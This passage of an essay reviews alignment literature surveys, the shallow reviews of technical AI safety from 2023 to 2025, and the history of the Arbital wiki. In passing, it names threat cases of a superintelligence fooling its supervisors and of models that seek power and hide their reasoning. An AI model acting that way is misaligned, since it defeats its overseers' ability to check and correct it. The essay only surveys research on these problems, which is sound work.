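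Academics were harder to include. In the comments on the post, David Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, called their absence "a pretty glaring oversight". Lifland invited the missing groups to send short write-ups, but somebody objected that these researchers had already published their work and shouldn't have to explain it again. Larsen then spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites. He could summarise the work quickly but struggled to tell what had motivated it. Krueger replied that the community should judge research by its technical content rather than its motives, since some work done for other reasons was more relevant than work done for the sake of safety.

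The opinions depend heavily on forecasts. Larsen gave a median forecast of about ten years until AI matches people across the board, and was about 95 percent sure that deep learning, the current way of training AI, would be enough to reach that point. He therefore doubted that slow theoretical work would be ready in time, and said he would be much more hopeful about it with more time. Lifland's median was 25 to 30 years. Readers who disagree with Larsen about timing have reason to discount many of his verdicts, even if the descriptions above them are sound.

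Lifland assessed Ought, a nonprofit where he had once worked, which hoped that developers would supervise an AI's reasoning steps rather than just its results. He put the chance that such systems could compete at 10 percent, the chance that they would then be much safer at 3 percent, and the chance that Ought would then build advanced AI or strongly influence whoever did at 1 percent. The product is 0.003 percent. A commenter pointed out that the last condition applies to almost all alignment research, because nearly everyone outside the leading companies has to persuade somebody else to use their ideas. Without that condition, the estimate is a hundred times higher.

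### Agent foundations in several surveys

Agent foundations appears in most of these surveys. In 2016 Larks described MIRI's version of it as an attempt to find the right way to think about agents by looking for places where current models fail. He used almost the same sentence in 2017 and 2021. The description was general enough to stay true while the research changed from agents that reason about themselves to a new way to work out which events come before others.

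His account of MIRI's plans went out of date much faster than his description of agent foundations. In 2016 he wrote that MIRI was turning towards machine learning, which he thought was possibly a mistake. In the next edition, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, he reported that the change had been smaller than he expected. By the 2021 edition, MIRI had started a different, mostly secret programme, declared it a disappointment and lost most of its engineers.

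The surveys also differed in what they assessed. Larks valued the work because so few other people would do it. Nanda explained its rationale, that researchers can't reliably align an AI while still confused about what goals and intelligence are. Larsen and Lifland called it wonderful work that probably wouldn't connect with real systems in time. These judgements are compatible, but they would leave a donor, a student and a research manager with different impressions.

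Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complicated for it to model exactly. MIRI named it as one of its two most interesting public projects of 2020, but Larks left it out of both the 2020 and 2021 editions of his survey. When a reader asked why, he accepted that it probably belonged. The 2022 post explains it at length, and another reader complained that this project, largely the work of one person, had received more detail than DeepMind's team of more than 20. The column giving each group's size, which that reader had asked for, partly corrects the impression.

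Even the newest survey was slightly out of date when it appeared, because it listed the Alignment Newsletter among DeepMind's current work about a month after what turned out to be the last issue. The entry remained after a round of corrections from Shah himself. Larsen and Lifland had not promised to revise the post and had invited others to write new versions. They last updated it in the autumn of 2022, and almost two years later a reader asked for an update.

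### Evidence of use

Some donors told Larks, sometimes years afterwards, that the reviews had helped them, but they rarely said how much money was involved. The best-known reader was probably Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who mentioned the reviews, though Larks knew of nothing he had done as a result. Outside the forums, Giving Compass, a site for donors, ran an extract from an early edition in which Larks called MIRI's work a long shot that nobody else could replace, but this doesn't show that anyone followed the advice.

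There is better evidence that people used the reviews as a reading list. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong called them one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research and had consulted them several times. Shah looked forward to each edition because it showed him how much his own newsletter missed. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* gives Larks more credit for drawing conclusions about the field's direction than for the summaries, on the grounds that drawing conclusions is much harder.

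The 2022 post has more links from later work, including a guide for newcomers, a list of alignment organisations, a donor's account of where they were giving in 2024, and a 2024 curriculum from MATS. The MATS link is weaker evidence than it looks, because Larsen had written most of the post there, but it shows that a training programme still found the post worth linking to after 18 months. A curator at LessWrong recommended the post as an easy way to see what everyone was doing. One reader planned to send it to people new to the field, and another had often seen people link to it for newcomers.

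Larsen and Lifland listed surveys by Larks, Nanda and Hubinger among their predecessors, and used Hubinger's comparison to argue that every known plan for preventing deception depended on interpretability. In 2023 Gavin, a writer of the first shallow review, contrasted it with "the late Larks reviews", which had been mainly for donors. A reader of Larks's last edition had asked for a 2022 update because the newer overviews were good on the research but did not help with deciding where to donate.

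## The shallow reviews of technical AI safety since 2023

The shallow reviews, which Gavin started in 2023, are annual lists of current work on technical AI safety. They are meant for somebody who wants to look up a half-remembered idea, choose a research topic or find the right person to ask. They now cover several times as many works as the nearly 120 a year that Larks found it painful to assess for donors, but in much less detail. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) is based on about an hour's work per entry, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), from Gavin's research consultancy Arb Research, is based on about two.

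### The research agenda as a unit

The reviews sort work by research agenda rather than by paper or organisation. One group can work on many agendas, and sometimes only the social ties between a leader and some collaborators hold an agenda together. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is a very coherent agenda. "Iterative alignment", the routine work of improving a model by training it on judgements of its outputs, has no leader, and many of the people doing it wouldn't think of it as an agenda.

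In 2025 the team sorted the field into about 70 agendas. A typical entry has these fields:

- A summary of one or two sentences.
- A theory of change, which is the route by which the work might make AI safer.
- The problems it could help with, from a list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. One is that human values are hard to specify, and another is that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors.
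- A general approach, such as engineering, studying behaviour or studying a model's internal algorithms.
- A target case, which is how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. In the optimistic case, models reason honestly in text that people can read. In the worst case, they seek power and hide their reasoning.
- Some names, an estimate of full-time staff, and the funders.
- Published critiques.
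- The year's outputs, with links.

The theory of change is probably the most useful field for a newcomer, because papers often leave it out. But sometimes the reviewers had to supply it themselves. In 2024 they marked the theory for iterative alignment as "imputed". It consisted of assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. The 2025 edition puts much the same text in quotation marks without that label, so a reader could mistake it for a proponent's own words.

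The staff estimates are rough. In 2025 the entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff. The philosopher David Chalmers is on both lists, although his paper appears only under "other interpretability". The duplicated names are also on the review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). The team split and merged many agendas as it worked, so it may have divided one entry in two and kept the old details for both. The estimate for iterative alignment went from more than 1,000 people in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, which looks like a new guess rather than a real drop in staff.

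Readers also can't add up the outputs across agendas, because a paper can appear under several. "Subliminal Learning", a paper on how models pass on traits through hidden signals in data, is listed under three.

Funding was even harder to record. The 2024 edition had a field for publicly announced funding, partly to help funders see what others had already paid for. Its entry on control evaluations, which are mostly the work of Redwood Research, lists $6,398,000. The entry on using people's behaviour to learn what they want lists "more than $1,500" for at least ten staff. Anthropic's lists $4 billion, with a note that the share for safety is unknown. The 2025 edition has no funding totals.

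### One agenda in three editions

Steve Byrnes studies the brain circuitry behind people's social and moral instincts. He hopes that understanding this circuitry would let researchers adapt parts of it to train an AI with similar motives. His agenda appears in all three editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Social-instinct AGI | Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI Safety |
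| Part of the review | Control the thing | Control the thing | Safety by construction |
| Approach and target case | No such fields | Cognitive, worst case | Cognitive, worst case |
| Estimated staff | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Funder | Astera | Astera Institute | Astera Institute |
| Critiques | "?" | Not found | One, by Tsvi BT |
| Outputs | – | Three, all by Byrnes | Six, some by other people |

The 2024 reviewers at first left out Byrnes's agenda. He commented that he had been in the previous edition, said he didn't mind, and linked to an account of his current work. One of the reviewers then restored the entry. Without Byrnes's comment, a reader comparing the two editions might have concluded that he had stopped working on the agenda.

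The theory of change hardly altered in three years, but the classification changed more. The agenda is now listed under "Safety by construction", a category for approaches that try to give assurances about an AI's outputs, alongside work on formal guarantees. The 2025 outputs include papers and posts by Seth Herd, by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead, but Byrnes is still the only person in the names field. The higher staff estimate may therefore mean that the reviewers had begun to count related work by others, rather than that Byrnes had hired anyone.

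A reader of all three entries would learn that the agenda was active, who funded it and where to start reading, but not whether Byrnes had made progress. The reviewers avoid commenting on quality, and in 2024 they warned that activity is not progress. Somebody had told them not to publish the review because its length would mislead people into thinking that the field had achieved a lot.

### How the search grew

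For the first edition, Gavin included anything he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He thought the list was probably a couple of months out of date and expected it to contain more than ten false claims.

In 2024 the reviewers started from that list. They collected every post on the Alignment Forum, read the top 100 by karma and novelty, and searched preprints and conferences for work that never appears on the forums. They chose what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them.

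The 2025 search was much more systematic. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the team gathered all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged AI, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and preprints whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", a term some academics prefer. It also used the link collections of Johannes Gasteiger, Daniel Paleka and Zvi Mowshowitz. This is better evidence that their digests contribute to later work than the digests' own statistics are.

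After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team wrote software to automate more of the work. Language models extracted details such as titles, discarded links that seemed irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. This process systematically missed some things, so people rechecked and reclassified the links it had kept. The filter was deliberately cautious, but this could not recover links it had wrongly discarded. The team also asked a model to build a better set of categories from the papers, but was unimpressed by the result.

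| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | – | About 1 hour | About 2 hours |
| Links in the review | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Money for the review | None | Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Also published | – | Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet, website, data and code |
| Main division | Understanding, control, AI assistance, theory | Much the same, plus safety by design | Black-box and white-box methods, among others |

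For the 2025 search, Arb reports more than 2,000 links in the raw scrape, 3,300 candidates in the published data, and either 700 or 800 links in the finished review. These figures probably describe different stages, because the team added many links by hand. The finished review includes between a fifth and a quarter of the candidates.

Most of the increase in links since 2024 must have come from a more thorough search. Arb estimates that the field grows by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, unless each researcher also began to publish far more.

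Two hours on each of 70 agendas comes to about 140 hours, nearly twice what Larsen and Lifland spent on their map of the field in 2022. That excludes time spent on the software, the checking and a 6,000-word editorial, which the team published separately. The editorial got 248 points on LessWrong and the review got 191, so opinion once again scored a little higher than reference work.

### What the reviewers expect to miss

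The reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover, and they use only public information. They tried to include early and unclear ideas but think they mostly failed, and that the review mainly contains work on problems people already know how to write papers about. This bias disadvantages the more tentative work on the forums. Arb Research warns that a paper's or person's absence from the review is not strong evidence against their relevance. In 2024 the reviewers also noted that organising the review by agenda leaves out exploratory research that lacks a manifesto.

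The reviews also exclude policy, misuse and most security work, so they don't cover questions such as whether governments could slow down AI development.

The reviews are weak on critiques. In at least 20 entries in the 2024 edition, the reviewers report finding none. In some cases nobody may have criticised the work, but experts such as Rohin Shah often send their objections privately, and an hour isn't long enough to find every public critique. For 2025 the team searched links on LessWrong and citations on Google Scholar, and still thought its coverage of critiques was severely lacking.

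Some of the critiques they did find were poor. In 2024 a reader objected to two of those listed for guaranteed safe AI, a plan to have AI systems prove that their actions are safe. The reader argued that Adam Gleave's remarks expressed doubt without giving reasons, and pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares was only an attempt to summarise the plan. One of the reviewers kept the link to Gleave's remarks and put the objection in a footnote. The reader had already made the correction about Soares under the 2023 edition and pasted it in again. By 2025 Soares was no longer listed as a critic.

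### Agendas that people dropped

Each edition has a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. The 2024 and 2025 editions also list groups that are still active but published nothing relevant that year. In 2025 the team first contacted people from most of these agendas, in case it had missed something. The graveyard is the closest thing the field has to a record of abandoned work, and so to an answer to the complaint that the field doesn't reliably build on past progress.

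The 2024 graveyard included the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agent foundations, and a project on how language models interact with one another. The 2025 graveyard included half of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI from small programs that people can understand, had a full entry in 2024 but was listed among the groups without public outputs in 2025.

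These lists record that something stopped, but hardly ever give the reason. A researcher who wanted to revive an idea would have to find out whether it had failed, its funding had run out, or its main proponent had merely taken another job.

Deciding when an agenda is dead is also hard. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. In 2024 the reviewers put the team's name in the graveyard but kept the agenda among the active ones. A reader protested that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and that its leaders had left. A reviewer replied that others were still pursuing the idea, and the reader agreed. The distinction between a team and its agenda matters a lot to somebody looking for a job but barely to somebody looking for papers.

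Other agendas change their names. Shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences, had entries in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 reviewers called the entry "descendants of" shard theory and listed gradient routing, a way to confine a capability to one part of a network. In 2025 shard theory has no entry, but a paper on gradient routing appears under methods for removing capabilities. Readers can discover this change only by comparing the editions.

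A large agenda can also lose an important team without appearing in the graveyard. In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable features, and gave them lower priority. Arb lists the report among DeepMind's outputs. The entry on sparse autoencoders has 44 outputs, so a reader who looked only at that number would think the technique was thriving.

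### Invented titles in the 2025 edition

The reviewers ask readers to report mistakes and have often fixed them quickly. In 2024 Alex Altair sent corrections to the name, staff estimate, target case and problem listed for his small group, along with the name of a missing colleague, and a reviewer made the changes. Other readers reported a duplicate row in the spreadsheet and a link to a deleted post.

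In 2025, AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, made a more serious complaint. The review's entry on the company listed three outputs: "Learning Representations of Alignment", "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions" and "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The commenter said that all three links led to real work by the group but that none of the titles existed. The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which did not seem to exist. Its link was a placeholder with "example-critique" in the address.

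The commenter concluded that a language model had made up plausible titles from the themes of AE Studio's work and that nobody had noticed. They named three real papers and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

Somebody else asked how much the reviewers had used AI. A team member answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their methods description. According to that description, the team gave language models one simple task at a time and closely checked the results. The tasks included extracting details from web pages and, near the end, formatting.

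This account could explain the false titles, because a model that fails to extract a title may invent one. It doesn't explain the critique, because there was no page to extract it from, and the team says it looked for critiques with citation tools and manual searches but doesn't mention a language model. In 2024 the same field in AE Studio's entry read "not found", which was more useful.

The mistakes remained even though Arb had asked ten friends to review the 80-page draft, and then 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Elsewhere, the review gives the correct titles of two other pieces of work by an AE Studio researcher.

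The reviewers did not reply to AE Studio in the comments, and they don't seem to have announced a correction. In June 2026 the entry still had three outputs, which could be either the invented titles or the three real ones.

At least two other errors remained in July 2026, both in the entry on synthetic data. It credits a paper on inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell a model to misbehave so that it behaves better later, to Said Boulite and colleagues. The entry on inoculation prompting correctly credits the paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The synthetic data entry also credits "Unsupervised Elicitation" to Haotian Jiang, while another entry correctly credits it to Jiaxin Wen. Wichers and Wen both appear in the synthetic data entry's names field, a few lines above the wrong names.

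Nobody has checked a random sample of the review's roughly 800 links, so the six known mistakes are little guide to its overall error rate. AE Studio's links to its own work were correct even though the titles weren't, so a reader who opens each link is fairly safe. But someone who copies titles and authors into a bibliography, or loads the published data into another tool, could spread the errors.

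### Money and the next edition

Gavin wrote the first edition without funding. Donors on Manifund paid for the second, with extra money from Open Philanthropy, which supported the third under its new name, Coefficient Giving. It also funds many of the agendas in the review. The review doesn't rank them, so a funder has less to gain from influencing it than a guide for donors. But the reviewers still choose what counts as an agenda and which critiques to link.

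In 2024 a reader suggested making the review a living document that researchers could edit through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The following year the team published its data and software there, and Ozzie Gooen's organisation, QURI, built a website for browsing the results. In December 2025 a team member said they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year, and would discuss it after recovering from the latest edition.

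Neither a continuous version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An annual edition would not be late yet, because the last one covered work up to 30 November and came out in mid-December. But the job gets bigger every year, and Arb expects that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense, even with help from language models.

### Academic surveys

Academics have written surveys of alignment too. The best known is probably *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. It sorts the field by concept, covering four properties that an aligned system should have (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), methods for training such a system, and methods for checking and governing it afterwards. A student who wants to know how training on human feedback works, and where it goes wrong, will learn far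 more from the survey than from a shallow review, which covers the subject in a few lines.

The survey is much less helpful for finding out who is working on what. Because it is written like a textbook, it doesn't need to record how many people work on an idea, who pays them or whether they have stopped, and it has little reason to give a one-person research programme its own entry. Its explanations of training methods can also stay useful for years, much longer than a list of a team's members, which can be wrong within months.

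The shallow reviews' website links to 18 other maps and reviews as complements. These include academic surveys, an international report for governments, a directory of funders and AE Studio's guide to the field.

### Evidence of use

There seems to be no count of how often academic papers cite the shallow reviews, so the best figures come from the forums. LessWrong lists ten links to the 2024 edition from later posts and comments. Two are from the 2025 edition, and four are from comments in career advice threads. The 2025 edition also had ten links by July 2026, including one from its companion editorial. The others include a research post on training models with text about well-behaved AI, two entries in a self-study journal, and two copies of a post on which kinds of alignment research would be good for all sentient beings.

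This pattern fits a directory, which people mostly send to newcomers or consult when they need a list of the options. One commenter had pointed several people to the first edition and wanted a new one because the field was changing so quickly. Another said each edition helped them understand the field's layout a little better.

Readers have also rated the reviews well, as the first edition's place in LessWrong's annual review shows. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, recorded 202 karma and 35 comments for the review by technicalities and colleagues, and recommends it for orientation rather than technical depth. Such an entry is weak evidence that people reuse the review, because the wiki's editors didn't need to draw on the review's contents to write it.

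Gooen's website reuses the data, though he built it for the reviewers. No independent project is known to have built on the 3,300 candidate links, which might be the most valuable part for anyone making a different map.

Coefficient Giving evidently thought the review was worth paying for, but no grantmaker has said publicly that an entry changed a grant. The 2024 reviewers wanted to help funders decide on grants and added a public funding field for that purpose, but they dropped it a year later.

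## The Arbital wiki

A newcomer can learn from a shallow review who is working on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction from its developers), but the review has room for only a line or two on the idea itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed the Arbital wiki to explain such ideas. Alexei Andreev started programming it in January 2015, and three years later he was closing the company behind it. Yudkowsky and the two other team members reviewed his account, *Arbital postmortem* (2018), before he posted it. Readers argued in the comments about why Arbital had failed, and some of their explanations are at least as good as his.

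### A route for each reader

Yudkowsky had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15, and had decided that long essays and linked blog posts didn't work well enough. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, he thought Wikipedia was badly suited to explaining things, though very good for looking up facts. Its readers start with such different knowledge that a good explanation for a programmer is too hard for a school student, and one written for the student would bore a mathematician. Writing a separate article for each audience wouldn't help much, because people find Wikipedia articles by searching for the obvious name.

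Arbital's writers gave each concept its own short page, sometimes with several versions on separate tabs. They also recorded which concepts each page required and which it taught, and the software used these records to plan a route through the wiki. According to Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge*, a single link could therefore suit everybody. For instance, a programmer learning a new language could skip the explanation of what a function is and go straight to how to write one in that language.

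The help pages for Arbital authors describe how the software built a path:

1. It listed the concepts the reader wanted to learn and removed any they already knew.
2. For each remaining concept, it looked for a page that taught it. If there were several, it scored them and, other things being equal, preferred the one with the fewest requirements.
3. It added that page's own requirements to the list and repeated the process until nothing was missing.
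4. It put the pages in order, so that readers met every concept before the pages that depended on it.

If two pages each required the other, the software broke the loop arbitrarily.

The team's showcase was a guide to Bayes' rule, the law of probability for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

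If one patient in five has a disease, the odds of having it are 1 to 4. If a positive test is three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, a positive result raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent.

At the start of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide, readers choose one of four descriptions of what they want:

| What the reader wants | What they get |
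|---|---|
| A basic understanding | 3 pages |
| Just the basics, fast, with algebra | 1 condensed page |
| The basics, and why people think the rule matters | 8 pages |
| Everything | 12 pages |

The three-page path has two pages of diagrams, followed by the odds form. The eight-page path adds five pages on what follows from the rule, such as why extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The full path adds four more ways of writing the equation. One of them takes the logarithm of both sides, which lets people add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. That page would make little sense without knowing about odds, so if a reader who hadn't learned about them asked for it directly, the software would look for a page that taught odds, then for whatever that page required, and put them all first.

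This worked only if the authors labelled every page correctly. On the last page of the Bayes guide, an editor complained that Arbital was wrongly treating a proof of the rule as a requirement. A label like that could add a proof to the route of a reader who wanted a gentle introduction. The authors also wrote the guide's lists of pages for readers by hand, so this showcase guide was partly a set of ready-made courses.

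The pages were also hard to write, because the software could put them in any order that satisfied the requirements, so an author couldn't be sure what a reader had just finished. Advice for Arbital authors mentions that Yudkowsky usually wrote the basic pages first, because then he knew what he had already explained. That is sensible for one person writing a whole guide, but it's much harder when ten people each write a few pages.

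### From one user to a dozen writers

Yudkowsky first proposed the project to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and said no. In January 2015 he still hadn't found a decent start-up idea, and he changed his mind because of Yudkowsky's track record. He thought that, at worst, he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky.

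Building for a single user can work if that user is typical and uses the product heavily, but few people write explanations as long and complicated as Yudkowsky's. He also asked for a lot of features, including some he didn't end up using. Andreev showed the early software to some people in about April 2015, and they were lukewarm. Andreev didn't understand the whole plan until that summer. It had five parts, which he and Yudkowsky would tackle roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma. Later that year Yudkowsky described the plan in a 55-page document.

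At the end of 2015 they opened a private version to MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked. It took many more months for anybody else there to start using it.

Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined in about April 2016, and the team changed the site's main subject from AI safety to mathematics. They thought a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely used or respected. By July, Andreev was describing the site as a platform for intuitive explanations of everything in mathematics (alexei, 2016, *Arbital*).

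The team invited people to write, hosted a writing party and ran a chat channel. Nate Soares of MIRI contributed a guide to logarithms. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, who produced a few pages every week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom had followed a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky.

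By then the team could see that things weren't going well. They relied on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how, and he often overruled them. He wasn't in the office every day, so they often had to wait for him. They spent months on the system of requirements, trying to make about 30 pages fit together exactly right, when writing a few hundred more pages would have settled many of their arguments. Eventually the three of them took over the decisions and asked Yudkowsky only for occasional advice.

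### Claims, burnout and closure

The team skipped the rest of the work on explanations and went straight to debate. They built the new version around "claims", which were pages with one proposition each, where users could record a probability or how strongly they agreed. Bloggers could reuse a claim in different posts, and readers could see at a glance where people disagreed. Yudkowsky had always wanted Arbital to do something like this eventually. He hoped people would need to have each argument only once, and that anyone could then look up how it stood, as they look up a city's population.

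LessWrong was at a low point, and the Arbital team hoped to attract its users. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, alexei and Eric B (2016) guessed that LessWrong would one day become an archive and Arbital its official replacement. In another announcement, Arbital denied that replacing LessWrong was an explicit goal, but offered to import its archives if the community wanted to move. The team had enough money for at least a year. To protect the quality of discussion, it ran a closed beta and let people in a few at a time.

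Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that most people in the rationalist community, which had grown up around LessWrong, would not put serious work into improving online debate. Rogstad and Zolayvar, who wanted to continue the existing plan, left.

Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, a blogging network that he planned to offer first to mathematicians. This time he wanted to build a better tool for something people already did. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers, and a good number replied enthusiastically. But in the summer he was again unable to work, and he finally gave up with the software about 70 percent finished. Arbital took more than four years of full-time programming, counting everyone on the team.

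### Who was going to write it?

Andreev's main conclusion was that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but almost nobody would write them. He also thought he had spent too much time building features and too little finding users. For example, he built a question-and-answer system but couldn't test it because there was nobody to ask questions.

One commenter was struck by how cheaply Andreev could have tested demand. Another, who had worked in start-ups, suggested that he could have asked people to write explanations before he had any software. He could also have built a simple website with only the reading features, in perhaps a week, to see whether they helped, or published one guide and counted how many readers signed up for more.

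When the team described the mathematics site to people, most loved the idea because they imagined reading it. Asking more people for their opinion would only have encouraged Andreev further. Asking them to write a finished page would have been a proper test, and when the team did this in 2016, it found about a dozen regular writers. That was more than the eight summarisers who worked on the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. It could have been plenty for a reference work on alignment, but it was far too few for a company that hoped to become the next Wikipedia.

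Few people wrote for Arbital, as Andreev said, but he had less reason to say that few would have, since not everyone who might have written for it got the chance. When Yudkowsky was appealing for investors, only invited users could edit or comment, because the team hadn't built the features for managing a crowd. The site was also hard to discover. One commenter searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside LessWrong's own little-read wiki. Another thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers if he had shared one good essay a month on Facebook, and assumed he was deliberately holding back until the product was finished.

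In 2016 the team invited several people to contribute, including the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan. Yuan promised to think about it but made only a handful of small edits, despite finding it almost too easy to write for Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. There, each question gives Yuan a topic and usually shows what the asker is confused about, and the asker votes for the answer or says thank you. An Arbital page seemed more like a Wikipedia article, with no particular reader and little credit for the author.

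Yuan also disliked writing modular sequences. Writers who contributed only a few pages had to rely on other people's explanations and fit in with their approach, even if they knew a better one. Writing the whole sequence meant remembering everything in the earlier pages while imagining many different readers. Yuan would have been happier explaining logarithms separately to Alice, then Bob, then Charlie.

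This diagnosis is more useful than blaming a general unwillingness to work. Yuan was already writing explanations without pay, but somewhere that rewarded it within minutes. Arbital's question-and-answer system, which Andreev stopped maintaining, could have supported that kind of exchange. The team might have found more writers if it had started by asking mathematicians to answer real questions and turned the best answers into pages, but this is only a guess because nobody tried it.

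Another reader wondered how Wikipedia could exist if Yuan's objections were decisive. Jan, one of the first registered users of Czech Wikipedia, answered that a dedicated community writes most of it, rather than random visitors, and that its members get feedback, see others improve their work, and gain responsibility and even power. Much of Jan's early work had been translating rules and setting up ways to settle disputes. He saw almost none of this "community design" in Andreev's account. Andreev mostly agreed with the criticism, but replied that Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community, had worked on this part-time.

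Wikipedia is also less demanding for new contributors. Commenters pointed out that it is easier to start an article there, and that people often join in because they notice a mistake and feel compelled to fix it. Arbital authors had to teach readers, which is harder than adding a fact.

### Yudkowsky's case for building first

Andreev and Yudkowsky had argued about users since 2015. In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky (2017) described a conversation with an unnamed founder who wanted to show people a primitive version of a product as soon as possible. Andreev later said he was that founder.

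Start-ups often begin with a "minimum viable product", the least they can build to find out whether anyone wants it. Yudkowsky thought this had to be the best tool in the world for at least one task, because otherwise people had no reason to switch to it. He thought Andreev had misunderstood it as the least that would run. Yudkowsky already expected people to ignore an early version that wasn't the best at anything, so he would learn nothing if they did. He was happy to watch volunteers try an unfinished version to find out what confused them, but he didn't think he could learn much about the final product from their lack of interest.

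He made a similar argument in the comments on *Arbital postmortem*. He wrote that he had never thought any version the team released was ready to attract many users, and that he had told them so. He had also designed incentives for writers from the beginning, but the team ran out of time before building them.

Yudkowsky predicted that users would come once the product was ready, which nobody could disprove until it was finished. He was right, though, that people's indifference to a bad prototype is poor evidence against a good product. Andreev estimated that the team had built about 15 percent of Yudkowsky's design in a year and a half. At that pace the full design would have taken ten years, although a bigger team could have gone faster. The order of the plan made the problem worse, because the explanations needed writers from the start but ratings and karma, which seem the most likely rewards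 for writers, were left until last.

Andreev came to think that detailed drawings of the screens would have been the best compromise. He could have shown people the full design after a month or two of work. He never made them, partly because he always felt the real product was only a month or two away.

One reader concluded that nobody had really tried Yudkowsky's idea and asked whether somebody should. Andreev agreed there was a good case for the first part, but thought a second attempt was impossible because the exact design existed only in Yudkowsky's head. Oliver Habryka, who had worked at Arbital before he ran LessWrong, agreed. He said that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people would quickly suggest things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. A critic answered that anyone who can't write a clear specification shouldn't be running a software project. That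 seems harsh on a project with no real precedent, but the weakness was serious, because three programmers worked for months on a product whose next step they couldn't predict.

Several of these problems arose because Arbital was a company that needed an enormous audience. A commenter noticed that Andreev had not explained in his long account how Arbital would earn money. Andreev replied that they had planned to make a lot, but that the steps between the product and the income were too indirect. By 2018 he also thought that AI safety had become respectable enough to support its own site. If he worked on something similar again, he would return to the original idea of an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety. He expected such a site to be limited by its supply of good content and readers.

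### Seven slow years, then a move

Andreev handed the software and other intellectual property to MIRI. The pages stayed online, but the site got worse. In 2019 emmab published a plain HTML copy in *Arbital Scrape V2* because the original was too slow to use and hard to search. Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, thanked emmab in the comments. About a year earlier he had asked for a copy of the data, but the people in charge had told him it was too difficult.

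GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, also hosted a copy of Arbital. The copy loaded much faster but lacked many of the original's features, including the menu for choosing between versions of a page and voting on claims.

In *Proposal* (2024), an exchange with the essayist Gwern about combining forums with wikis, Habryka wrote that Arbital was "slowly rotting away". Its search had broken, and the hosting company's restrictions made it very hard to fix. He was thinking of moving everything to LessWrong.

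RobertM and three colleagues announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* on 20 February 2025, eight years after Arbital had offered to import LessWrong. By then, they wrote, people could no longer register or log in to the old site, and its pages sometimes didn't load. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to copy the public pages, including about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky, and promised to redirect the old links once he approved the result.

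Copying only the text would have lost much of Arbital's structure, so the team rebuilt parts of LessWrong's wiki to match. Readers can now vote on claims, see a summary when they hover over a link, and switch between "lenses", different versions of a page on separate tabs. The team hoped that lenses would also prevent fights over edits, because somebody who dislikes a page can write a rival version without deleting the old one. Gwern had been pessimistic about competing versions in 2024. He knew of no wiki that had really succeeded with them, because there were usually too few editors to keep even one version going, and he gave Arbital as an example.

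Paths and requirements, Arbital's most original features, were imported only in a limited, read-only form. They remain on the imported pages, but nobody can add them to new ones. The mistake in the Bayes guide also remains. The imported copy of the guide's closing page, *Finishing your Bayesian path on Arbital* (Yudkowsky, So8res and alexei, 2016), still lists the proof as a requirement.

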